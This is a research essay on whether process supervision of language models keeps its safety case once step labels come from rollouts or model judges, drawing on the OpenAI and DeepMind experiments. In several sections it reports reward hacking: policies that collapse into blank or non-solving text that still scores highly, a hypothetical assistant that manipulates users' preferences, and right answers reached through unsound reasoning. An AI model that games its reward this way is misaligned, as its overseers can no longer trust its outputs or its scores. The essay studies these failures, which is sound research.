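# Does automatic step labeling keep the safety case for process supervision?

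## What process supervision promised and where step labels come from

Process supervision trains language models by giving feedback on each step of their written reasoning. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Ought, DeepMind and OpenAI argued that process supervision is safer, mainly because people would approve the reasoning itself. Software has since replaced people in producing most step labels, either by testing whether a step leads to correct answers or by asking another language model whether the step is sound. The safety argument assumed human approval, so it is unclear how much of it still applies.

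### Basic concepts

A language model that solves a problem usually writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and divide it into steps, often one per line. Consider a short problem. Pens come in boxes of 2. Ann buys 2 boxes and already has 3 pens at home. How many pens does she have? A good solution takes two steps:

- Two boxes with 2 pens each hold 2 × 2 = 4 pens.
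- With the 3 pens at home, Ann has 4 + 3 = 7 pens.

A model might instead begin with "2 boxes plus 2 pens makes 4 pens", then take the same second step and still arrive at 7. Adding boxes to pens is a mistake and would give the wrong total with boxes of 5, but checking the final answer cannot reveal it here.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats the model in training as a policy, a rule that chooses the next step based on the problem and the steps so far. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes many solutions, each solution gets a score called the reward, and training changes the model so that it writes high-scoring solutions more often. For the pen problem, a few lines of code can supply the reward by comparing the answer with 7. Where no such check exists, or where it reveals too little, developers train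 a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls reward models proxy objectives. The policy learns to write solutions that the reward model scores highly, which may not be the solutions the developers want.

An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Their training can be almost identical except for the labels. At a given point in the text, the model outputs a probability p, and training applies a penalty of −log p if the label there is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. As Lambert explains, an ORM gets one label for the whole solution, copied onto every token (a word or word fragment), while a PRM gets a separate label at the end of each step. In the careless pen solution, the ORM's label is 1 throughout, including on the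 sentence that adds boxes to pens. An attentive person labeling steps for a PRM would label that sentence 0.

Reward models are also used outside training, in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N solutions to the same problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A PRM scores each step, so developers have to combine the scores into one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied the step probabilities. If a PRM gives the careless first step 0.1 and the second step 0.9, the solution scores 0.09, while a solution with 0.95 on both steps scores about 0.90. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, so claims about what a model has an incentive to do mostly concern reinforcement learning, where the scores change the model's later behavior.

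### The oversight case

Three texts contain most of the argument that process supervision is safer. Stuhlmüller and Byun made it in April 2022 in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, included it in the discussion of their experiment later that year, and Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, gave it a short section in 2023. The three texts are not independent, since Stuhlmüller and Byun credit any new ideas in their post mainly to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato, Uesato and colleagues cite the post, and Lightman and colleagues cite both earlier texts. The argument contains five claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

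1. Endorsement: a person approved the reasoning.
2. Soundness: right answers come from right reasoning.
3. Incentives: an action earns nothing from its later consequences, so the model has nothing to gain from gaming or tampering with outcome measures.
4. Readability: people can follow the reasoning.
5. Reach: the method works where nobody can check an outcome.

Lightman and colleagues' argument relies on human endorsement. Process supervision, they write, rewards an aligned chain of thought directly, while outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for aligned behavior. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), says the benefit is that the model is trained to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". Even with human labels, this endorsement is indirect. People label a sample of solutions, a reward model learns from those labels,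 and the reward model then scores reasoning that nobody has read. Still, the process starts with a person who looked at a step and accepted it.

Uesato and colleagues measure soundness with the trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong reasoning step. They leave out solutions with wrong answers because those are easy to filter out by checking the answer, which doesn't catch a wrong step that leads to a right answer. A student who learned arithmetic from the careless pen solution would learn its mistake of adding boxes to pens.

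The incentives claim is the most relevant to advanced AI. It concerns reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that any outcome measure for a complicated goal is a proxy that cannot fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. A capable enough system will raise its score in the easiest way, which may be to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution. In a milder example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction over many conversations could nudge its users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action by itself, an action might still shift what they want, but their higher ratings later on would not count toward the reward for that action, so training would not favor it. One could also keep the outcome measure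 and penalize any tampering that is found. Uesato and colleagues answer that this works only for tampering someone can detect, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure whether an assistant had influenced its users' preferences.

This argument depends on two conditions. The score for a step must not depend on what happens afterwards, and the training procedure must not credit an early step with the rewards of later ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning violates the second condition even when each step has its own score, because it maximizes the sum of rewards over the whole sequence. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in their process-based training by treating every step as a separate episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, later built a training method around the same restriction. They acknowledge that it does not prevent all reward hacking, because a step that looks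 better to the overseer than it is still earns an undeserved reward immediately.

Uesato and colleagues argue that process feedback selects for steps that its human raters understand, whereas training on outcomes may produce a strategy that nobody can follow if that strategy is the easiest way to a good result. The drawback of process feedback is that raters have to understand the work. A company can optimize a computer chip's layout by measuring its power consumption and area, but to supervise the design step by step, it would need people who know in detail how to lay out a chip.

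Readable reasoning may also be a poor guide to what the model computes. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Steven Byrnes objects that each printed step is the outcome of hidden computation, so calling the sequence a process is "almost a shell game". Uesato and colleagues had already conceded that a written trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning. Stuhlmüller and Byun had also conceded that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent. Their remedy was to build systems from small parts with understandable roles and to limit the opaque computation inside each part. Asking a large language model to write its reasoning line by line does much less than that. Byrnes distinguishes Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal from one he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, which allows any amount of hidden thinking between steps and forbids only training signals that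 pass through real-world consequences. He thinks Karnofsky's version does remove one danger, the gradual, unnoticed reinforcement of power-seeking, but could make a very capable system close to useless.

Ought was building a research assistant, so it was drawn more immediately to the claim that process supervision could reach tasks where outcomes are hard to measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun say that collecting outcome data ranges from expensive to impossible for forecasts over decades, policy decisions and theoretical research. People nevertheless trust some conclusions before seeing results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. A person deciding whether to take iron supplements can search for studies, check whether each is a randomized trial with a low risk of bias, discard those that fail and combine the rest.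 Someone can judge each of those steps without learning whether the supplements helped. Uesato and colleagues reach a similar rule of thumb, which is to use outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and process feedback for the rest. Both early experiments, however, used math problems with known answers, and Lightman and colleagues say nobody knew how well their results would generalize beyond math.

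### Three sources of labels

Every version of process supervision needs labels showing which steps are good. Human annotators can provide them by reading a solution and marking its steps. OpenAI's labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, while DeepMind's annotators marked the first major mistake, which determined the labels of all the steps before and after it.

To produce a rollout label for a step, software gives a model, called the completer, the solution up to that step and has it write several continuations. The label depends on how many of them reach the known correct answer. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a widely used version of this method, defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer".

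A judge label comes from a language model that reads the problem and the reasoning and returns a verdict on the step. The judge may be a general-purpose model with suitable instructions. It does not need the correct answer, although some developers supply it.

*FreePRM* (2025) divides the automatic methods the same way, into those that infer a step's correctness from final outcomes and those that use a model as critic. Some methods fall outside the three groups. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that labels steps with formal verification software, others that derive step scores from outcome labels without labeling any steps, and one that sends a step to a person only when the automatic signal is uncertain.

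The cost of human step labels pushed the field toward automatic ones. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) estimates that for N problems, with n sampled solutions each and an average of m steps per solution, labeling every step by hand takes on the order of N × n × m judgments. If each problem has one known answer, outcome supervision needs only N reference answers, because a program can grade all the samples against them. With 1,000 problems, 100 solutions each and 5 steps per solution, that is 1,000 reference answers against roughly 400,000 human judgments, even if the answer check labels the last step. Longer reasoning widens the gap, and harder problems require more expensive annotators. Uesato and colleagues used a single dataset of grade-school problems partly because recruiting people able to evaluate the reasoning was a large up-front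 cost. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also attributes the growing interest in automatic labels to human annotation being laborious, costly and hard to scale.

Automatic labels also looked good enough. On 116 samples in *OVM*, GPT-4 agreed with each of three human labelers 86 to 87 percent of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 88 to 91 percent of the time. But rollouts take a lot of computation because every step needs its own batch of continuations, and *FreePRM* lists noisy labels as a drawback of automatic methods generally.

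### How fine the feedback is, and what it is based on

Zheng and colleagues present the choice of label source as a trade-off between fidelity and scale, with an automatic label as a cheaper and less accurate reading of what a human would have said. This is a fair description of judge labels, but it fits rollout labels less well. A rollout label measures how often a step leads to the right answer, rather than whether the step is right. In the pen problem, the careless first step is "2 boxes plus 2 pens makes 4 pens". A competent completer will nearly always continue by adding 3 and writing 7, so the step gets a high label. Sampling a thousand continuations would make the estimate more precise, but the bad step would still score close to 1.

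The word "process" covers two properties that are easy to confuse. One is how finely the feedback divides a solution, and the other is what the feedback is based on. They vary independently:

| | Based on the result | Based on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One score per solution | Checking the final answer | Grading a whole proof on its argument |
| One score per step | Rollout labels | Human or judge labels of the step itself |

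Uesato and colleagues saw the problem before rollout labels became common. They noted that a person who rates intermediate steps might be evaluating the steps directly or might be "deferring to evaluations of their resulting outcomes". In the second case, the feedback is still given step by step, but it is outcome-based.

Much of the later technical literature defines process supervision only by how fine-grained its rewards are. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome and process rewards as differing in granularity. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, distinguish the two by the "temporal resolution" of the rewards. In their setting, each step h of a solution with H steps has a true reward r_h. Process supervision reveals every r_h, and outcome supervision reveals only the total, R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H. They prove that learning from the totals is statistically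 no harder than learning from the separate rewards, up to factors polynomial in H, as long as the training data cover the relevant situations well enough.

That theorem bears on whether step labels are worth paying for, but it has little bearing on safety because it assumes that R is the sum of the true step rewards. If r_h measured soundness, the careless pen solution would have to receive a lower total than the good one. A program that checks whether the answer is 7 gives both the same mark, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

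Real labels often mix the two bases. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from their labelers but showed them the correct final answers, to help them catch their own misunderstandings. The DeepMind annotators had full reference solutions, and their instructions counted a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect or if the correct solution could no longer be reached without undoing it. The second condition depends on the outcome. Judge labels can mix the two bases as well. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), GPT-4o rated the steps, and a step it rated "Neutral" counted as correct if the final answer was correct and as incorrect otherwise. To know what a label is based on, one therefore has to know what the human or judge saw and how the developers used the verdict, as well as which of them produced it.

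The incentives claim depends on what the step labels are based on. Farquhar and colleagues require that the approval of an action not depend on observing its consequences, and they note that this rules out several automatic ways of generating step feedback, including the rollout method of *Math-Shepherd*. They accept approval from another AI model if that model judges the action by its apparent merits. A recent review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), doesn't make the safety argument but similarly notes that rollout estimates remove the need for a human to label each step while remaining "anchored to the final target".

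Stuhlmüller and Byun warned that outcome-based optimization is an attractor. A team starts with a system whose parts each have an understandable job, and it tracks some overall measure of performance. End-to-end training can almost always improve that measure, so the team adjusts the parts to raise it, and before long nobody can interpret a part in isolation. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where structured systems lost out to networks trained end to end. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that process-based systems might also be stable, for instance if one component reviewed proposed changes and rejected any that blurred another component's role. They admitted that this pull was weaker, and that it assumed a fairly clear line between parts with a well-defined role and parts without one. Rollout labels make that line hard to draw because each step has its own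 score, as a separately supervised part would, but the score comes entirely from the final answer.

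## OpenAI's 2023 experiment: what the human labelers approved

Lightman and colleagues' experiment provides the human baseline for judging automatic step labels. OpenAI paid people, many of them doctoral students in mathematics and physics, to judge each step of GPT-4's solutions. It released their labels as the PRM800K dataset, which researchers were still using to train reward models in 2026.

### Design and results

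The problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems with known answers. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step. After filtering, the resulting dataset, PRM800K, contained about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get the job, labelers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time on 30 test questions. OpenAI mixed in more test questions later and removed labelers whose work became too inaccurate.

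The labelers stopped at the first error, which kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of feedback give the same information about a solution whose steps are all correct, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake when the solution is wrong. The rule also limited the labelers' work, since grading a solution without an answer key already requires looking for the first mistake.

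OpenAI trained a PRM on the human labels and an ORM on automatic answer checks, then compared them by best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems that neither had seen in training. The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, each reward model picked its highest-scoring one, and a program checked the final answer. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no reward model, served as a baseline. A further test used recent questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), published too late to be in GPT-4's training data. Lightman and colleagues report these shares of correct answers:

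| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems, up to 1,860 solutions each | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| 234 recent exam questions, 100 solutions each | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions. The individual exams were short, though, so the PRM's lead over the ORM in calculus, 86.7 to 68.9 percent, amounts to 39 correct answers against 31.

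All these figures measure only whether the final answer was correct. A chosen solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as a success, so the results are only indirect evidence of sound reasoning. OpenAI did not measure trace error, which DeepMind had measured the year before.

### What a positive label meant

A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress toward the solution, and all other steps were negative. Under the labelers' written instructions, verifying a step should take no more than about 30 seconds, perhaps with a calculator or a quick search for a theorem. A step that required pencil and paper was bad even if it was true. Labelers were therefore enforcing readability as well as correctness. Rollout labels don't enforce readability, because a completer that can follow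 a terse step will reach the right answer from it anyway. Judge labels can in principle. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses nearly the same criteria for its step ratings, including marking a step bad if it takes extensive effort to verify.

OpenAI's instructions defined progress loosely, so the progress requirement was less like outcome feedback than it sounds. A good step was one a smart person might reasonably try, even if it led in the wrong direction, as long as that was not yet obvious. OpenAI allowed such steps because it wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts. A step that restated an earlier one or said "Good job!" got a neutral label. The requirement also hardly affected the headline result, since OpenAI counted neutral steps as positive when it scored solutions. Counting them as negative would have lowered the PRM's result from 78.2 to 77.4 percent.

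At the last line, labelers also had to consider whether the solution was complete. In the instructions' example, the problem is to solve x² + x = 0. Rewriting the equation as x(x + 1) = 0 is good. Assuming that x is not 0 and dividing both sides by x to get x + 1 = 0 is also good or at least acceptable, since nothing in that step is false. But the final line "x = −1" is bad because the solution never dealt with the case x = 0. A labeler could judge this from the reasoning alone.

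### Where the correct answers came in

Labelers saw the correct answer as well as the reasoning. In a published screenshot of the labeling tool, a problem about a fraction ends with "(Answer: 14)". Labelers who know the answer is 14 can still judge each step on its merits, but they are likely to check a step that leads toward 12 more carefully than one that leads toward 14. Lightman and colleagues do not report any test of how much seeing the answer influenced the labels.

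Answer checks also determined which solutions people read. Labels are most useful where the current PRM is wrong. For about 95 percent of the dataset, OpenAI therefore ranked the generator's solutions by PRM score and sent labelers the highest-ranked ones with wrong final answers. Lightman and colleagues call these "convincing wrong-answer solutions". Each must contain at least one mistake the PRM had missed. OpenAI did this for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. In the finished dataset, about 73 percent of the labeled steps were correct, but only 14 percent of the solutions ended correctly.

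This selection rule made good use of expensive labor, but it left out the cases that matter most for the soundness claim. Solutions with correct answers reached labelers only when researchers inserted them deliberately or the automatic grader made an error. The rule would have excluded the careless pen solution, which adds boxes to pens and still arrives at 7. Any ability the PRM had to spot bad reasoning behind a right answer therefore came mostly from training on mistakes in solutions with wrong answers.

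This use of answers does little to weaken the incentives claim. The answer key guided the choice of solutions and helped labelers check themselves, but no label measured what happened after a step, and a model cannot tamper with the answers to old competition problems. PRM800K provides weaker support for the claim that process supervision extends to tasks without checkable outcomes. In a talk OpenAI posted in July 2023, Lightman said the approach suits mathematical proofs because people can check each step without a final answer. Labelers could check proofs this way, but OpenAI's method of choosing solutions would need a substitute for the answer key.

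### A large reward model in place of people

The main comparison between the PRM and the ORM was not a clean one, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. The PRM learned from solutions chosen for being wrong and convincing. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a separate dataset about ten times as large. Hiring people to label identical data for both would have cost too much, so OpenAI had its large PRM label solutions for much smaller models, which had used roughly 200 times less computation in pretraining. The small reward models trained on the same solutions with different labels:

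- **Answer check:** one label per solution, based on the final answer.
- **Whole-solution verdict:** one label per solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- **Step labels:** the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first one it rejected.

The large PRM tended to rate steps too favorably, so OpenAI counted a step as wrong whenever the model assigned more than a 20 percent probability to a negative label.

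Step labels produced the best reward models at every dataset size, and whole-solution verdicts did better than answer checks. These comparisons help separate the effect of what feedback is based on from the effect of how finely it divides a solution. A whole-solution verdict is as coarse as an answer check but depends on the reasoning. OpenAI attributes its advantage to solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong route, which an answer check rewards. The advantage also suggests that the large PRM could recognize such solutions despite seeing few of them in training. Step labels add the location of the first mistake. Lightman suggested in his talk that much more data might make up for not knowing the location. The theorem of Jia and colleagues gives some support to this idea, although it concerns totals of step rewards, and a pass-or-fail verdict contains less information than a total.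 OpenAI did not test the remaining combination, step labels based on the result, which rollouts later provided.

The cleanest evidence for process supervision in the 2023 experiment comes from labels produced by a model rather than people. They were close to what are now called judge labels, except that the model had learned from human verdicts. The estimate that choosing convincing wrong answers makes labeling 2.6 times as data-efficient also comes from the model's labels.

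The large PRM made mistakes that a small model learning from it could copy. In one published example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five favorable outcomes out of 30, one per color, and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the color Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten favorable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted the generator's count. Rollouts would probably have caught this error, since any continuation that used the count would not reach the known answer.

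In 2023 it was unclear whether a model could judge steps without first learning from human step labels. Lightman, when asked whether GPT-4 could replace people in this role, called the evidence "pretty inconclusive so far" and said OpenAI often found the base model accepting obvious mathematical errors.

### The missing reinforcement learning

Lightman and colleagues used the human labels only to train reward models, as Lightman confirmed in his talk. They kept the generator fixed and left reinforcement learning for later work, so the experiment did not include the policy training that was supposed to produce the human-endorsed reasoning in OpenAI's announcement. They argued for the safety benefits but did not measure them.

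OpenAI's closest test of reward hacking was best-of-N selection. The more solutions a reward model has to choose from, the more likely it is that a wrong one will get a high score. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, while the PRM's held up. This result is encouraging, but the pressure was mild because the generator was not being trained to produce solutions the PRM scored highly.

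Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) later applied the stronger pressure in *Stop Summation*, training a PRM on PRM800K and using its scores as rewards. When rewards were summed across steps, the usual method, training collapsed almost at once. The PRM scored introductory steps highly, so the policy learned to write about how it would approach a problem without solving it. Scoring each solution by its worst step worked much better, though their best model also received answer checks on a tenth of the data.

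Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that even the worst-step method did not prevent collapse. They trained three policies against another PRM built on the human labels. When it supplied the only reward, one policy collapsed in fewer than 50 training iterations and a smaller one after several hundred. The third collapsed around iteration 30 and began giving blank or nonsensical responses, which the PRM scored highly. The labelers had never approved a blank response. They had read GPT-4's ordinary attempts at math problems, so the PRM's scores for anything very different were extrapolations from those labels.

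The incentives claim assumes that training treats each step separately. Neither of these methods does, so these failures do not refute it. But a blank response earns its high score immediately, so treating steps separately would not obviously have prevented the problem. Endorsement is the weakest part of the case, because human approval reaches the policy only through a reward model, and the policy can find text that the reward model scores highly but people would reject. Human labels also evidently did not guarantee a more robust reward model. Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM on the same solutions without human labels or answer checks, using a language model's own judgments of which steps were wrong. Two of the three policies completed training against it with no sign of reward hacking, while the third eventually learned to write a single sensible step and stop.

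### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is a loss, often of performance, that comes from making an AI system safer. Lightman and colleagues worried that pressure to deploy the most capable model would discourage developers from using methods with such a tax. Because the PRM selected correct answers more often than the ORM, they concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. DeepMind had found similar accuracy for both methods on grade-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to DeepMind using less step feedback.

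The evidence for a negative alignment tax is the accuracy of best-of-N selection in math and a few science exams. This supports the claim about performance, but the claim that the method is safer is still supported only by argument. OpenAI limited the conclusion to "at least in the math domain" in its announcement, and Lightman presented it as a possibility in his talk. More than a year later, the forum essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued for pursuing such methods but noted the "current practical absence" of robust ones.

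Lost performance is only one of the three alignment taxes that Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 experiment, describes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The others are the expense of development and delay before deployment. He counts payments for human feedback as a development expense, and by that measure process supervision with human labels had a large positive tax. Lightman said OpenAI "only got one go" at the full-scale experiment because a million labels cost so much, and that harder math would require rarer experts.

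Automatic labels avoid much of that expense and may perform nearly as well. Gadetsky and colleagues compared how well reward models choose the best of eight solutions. Across three math benchmarks, two PRMs trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 60.0 and 60.4 percent, and Math-Shepherd's PRM, trained on rollout labels, also averaged 60.4 percent. A developer who cares only about picking correct answers therefore has little reason to pay people to approve the reasoning.

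## DeepMind's 2022 experiment: a reward model trained on answers that learned to check steps

Lightman and colleagues judged reward models by how often they picked correct answers. Six months earlier at DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues had also measured how often a correct answer came with wrong reasoning. They found that a reward model trained only on answer checks reduced wrong reasoning almost as much as one also trained on human step labels. This is the best early evidence that answer-based feedback can preserve the soundness claim.

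### Design

DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Before further training, the model either learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset or started with five worked examples in its prompt and no other human reasoning. Uesato and colleagues count the first approach as process-based training because people wrote the steps.

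Some versions then went through reinforcement learning in a simple form called expert iteration. The model writes many solutions, a rule decides which to keep, and the model learns to imitate those. DeepMind compared three rules:

- Keep solutions with the correct final answer.
- Keep the solution with the highest ORM score out of 96.
- Build a solution step by step, each time keeping the candidate step with the highest PRM score out of 96.

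At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, DeepMind picked a random solution that agreed with the majority vote. With one, it used reranking, which weighted each solution's vote by its reward model score and picked the highest-scoring solution that reached the winning answer.

Human step labels were scarce. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed a test that required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. After removing unreliable annotators, DeepMind had labels for 1,560 solutions, or about 10,000 steps. With so little data, DeepMind started the PRM as a copy of the ORM. Comparing the two therefore shows what some human step labels add to an ORM, but gives little evidence about a PRM trained on human labels alone. The human labels also depended partly on outcomes, since annotators could mark a true statement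 as a major mistake because of where it led.

To measure trace error, DeepMind had two raters check 200 solutions with correct answers from each of ten model versions. The raters agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a whole solution was sound, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.915 for finding the first mistake in the training data, which contained many wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues explain that mistakes are usually clear-cut when the answer is wrong but can be subtle when it is right. They therefore report each trace error as a range, from the share of solutions that both raters marked as flawed to the share that at least one did.

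### Results

| Training | Choice of solution | Trace error (range) | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Human solutions, then answer checks | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Answer checks | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
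| Human solutions | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Human solutions, then answer checks | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

The first two rows compare answer-based and process-based training without a reward model. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, so checking only those answers would have missed most of the difference between them. Trace error was 19.8 percent for the model trained on answer checks and 11.4 percent for the one trained to imitate people.

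In one problem from the test set, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on answer checks correctly found that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. The answer and the arithmetic are right, but the second step makes no sense.

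DeepMind chose this example because it was bad. Five randomly chosen trace errors from the same model were more mixed. In one, the model calculated that a leaking boat had taken on 1.6 liters of water and then gave the correct answer, 16. In another, an annotator objected to a blank line in a solution that Uesato and colleagues considered correct.

With ORM reranking, the model trained on answer checks had a trace error of 12.4 percent. When DeepMind kept the reranking but replaced the answer checks in training with the ORM's scores, trace error fell to 5.5 percent. This is surprising, because the ORM had only learned to predict the result of the answer check, and did so imperfectly. Among the models that started from human solutions, trace error was 3.4 percent for the ORM version and 3.8 percent for the PRM version, with ranges that overlap almost completely.

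Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires process-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They also write that models trained directly on final answers did no better than 12.4 percent, but they overlook one of their own results. A model that imitated human solutions before training on answer checks reached 3.7 percent trace error with ORM reranking. Training on answer checks did little harm to a model that had already learned to write good solutions, at least over a few rounds.

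### Why the ORM agreed with the step labels

DeepMind compared the ORM's predictions on 913 steps with two sets of labels. The predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the answer labels, the kind the ORM was trained on, only 77 percent of the time.

Part of this gap would appear with any good predictor of final answers. Suppose a solution has three sound steps, then a mistake and a wrong answer. Every step gets an answer label of 0, even the first. But an ORM scores the first step without seeing the later mistake, so its best prediction is that the solution will reach the correct answer. That prediction matches the human label for the step but not the answer label.

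The last step is a better test, since by then the ORM has the whole solution. There, the human label and the answer check can differ only when the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM still agreed more with the human labels than with the answer check. It must have rejected more of these solutions than it accepted, though the answer check would have passed them all. There cannot have been many of them, because the comparison used only 162 solutions.

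Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM learned to recognize correct steps because this was easier than solving the problem internally and comparing answers. A model that relies on steps will give a flawed solution a low score even when its final answer happens to be right. The reranking results support this explanation. Choosing solutions with the ORM cut trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 percent for the model that imitated people. An ORM that checked only the answer would have had no basis for choosing between two solutions with the same answer.

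If this explanation is right, the ORM relied on the written reasoning because it could not predict the answer well enough without it. A stronger model might solve grade-school problems internally and have less need for the steps. Uesato and colleagues mention this possible dependence on the model's ability as one reason not to generalize. A later experiment suggests that easy problems can require little written reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems paired with solutions to unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid solution, yet they correctly answered nearly every problem that took up to four operations. Their accuracy was 20 percent on problems that took fifteen.

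Other researchers turned the idea that answer labels can produce step scores into a training method that needs only one label per response. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the score of a response y as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the model in training and a fixed reference model assign to the response, and β is a constant. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score can be split into one part per step. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels did not further improve performance on MATH problems, although better performance on MATH does not by itself show lower trace error.

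### Why mathematics may be a favorable case

Uesato and colleagues give a second reason for caution. Wrong reasoning rarely reaches the right answer in mathematics, but in other domains bad behavior may raise the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction. They therefore expected training on outcomes to encourage a correct process more strongly in mathematics than elsewhere.

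A little algebra shows why rarity may not be enough even in mathematics. Let p be the share of a model's attempts with sound reasoning, a the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and b the chance that an unsound one does. The share of right answers with unsound reasoning is then

(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same setup, with *a* close to 1, to show that a model can increase its reward through lucky answers. Suppose *a* is 1 and unsound reasoning succeeds 5 percent of the time. If 90 percent of attempts are sound, fewer than 1 percent of right answers have bad reasoning behind them. If only 20 percent are sound, the figure is about 17 percent. Lucky answers therefore make up a much larger share of successes on hard problems, where fewer attempts are sound.

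Training on answers may still increase p. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified version of GRPO, a common method that compares several solutions to the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the result averages (1 − p)(a − b)/σ for sound solutions and −p(a − b)/σ for unsound ones, so training favors sound reasoning as long as a is greater than b.

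The proof concerns averages, so a particular shortcut may still work more often than careful reasoning does. An unsound solution with the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one, and Wen and colleagues accept that training could reinforce biases that happen to produce right answers. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answer checks, the share of right answers with sound reasoning, as judged by a smaller model, rose steadily. But after 180 training steps, when the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

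### Right answers by wrong methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements use much harder problems than DeepMind's. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts on science benchmarks. They define a shortcut as searching, guessing or relying on memory at an essential step where the problem calls for a derivation. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81 percent metal by mass. The model remembered thallium sulfate and confirmed that the percentage fit, but never checked whether other salts would fit too.

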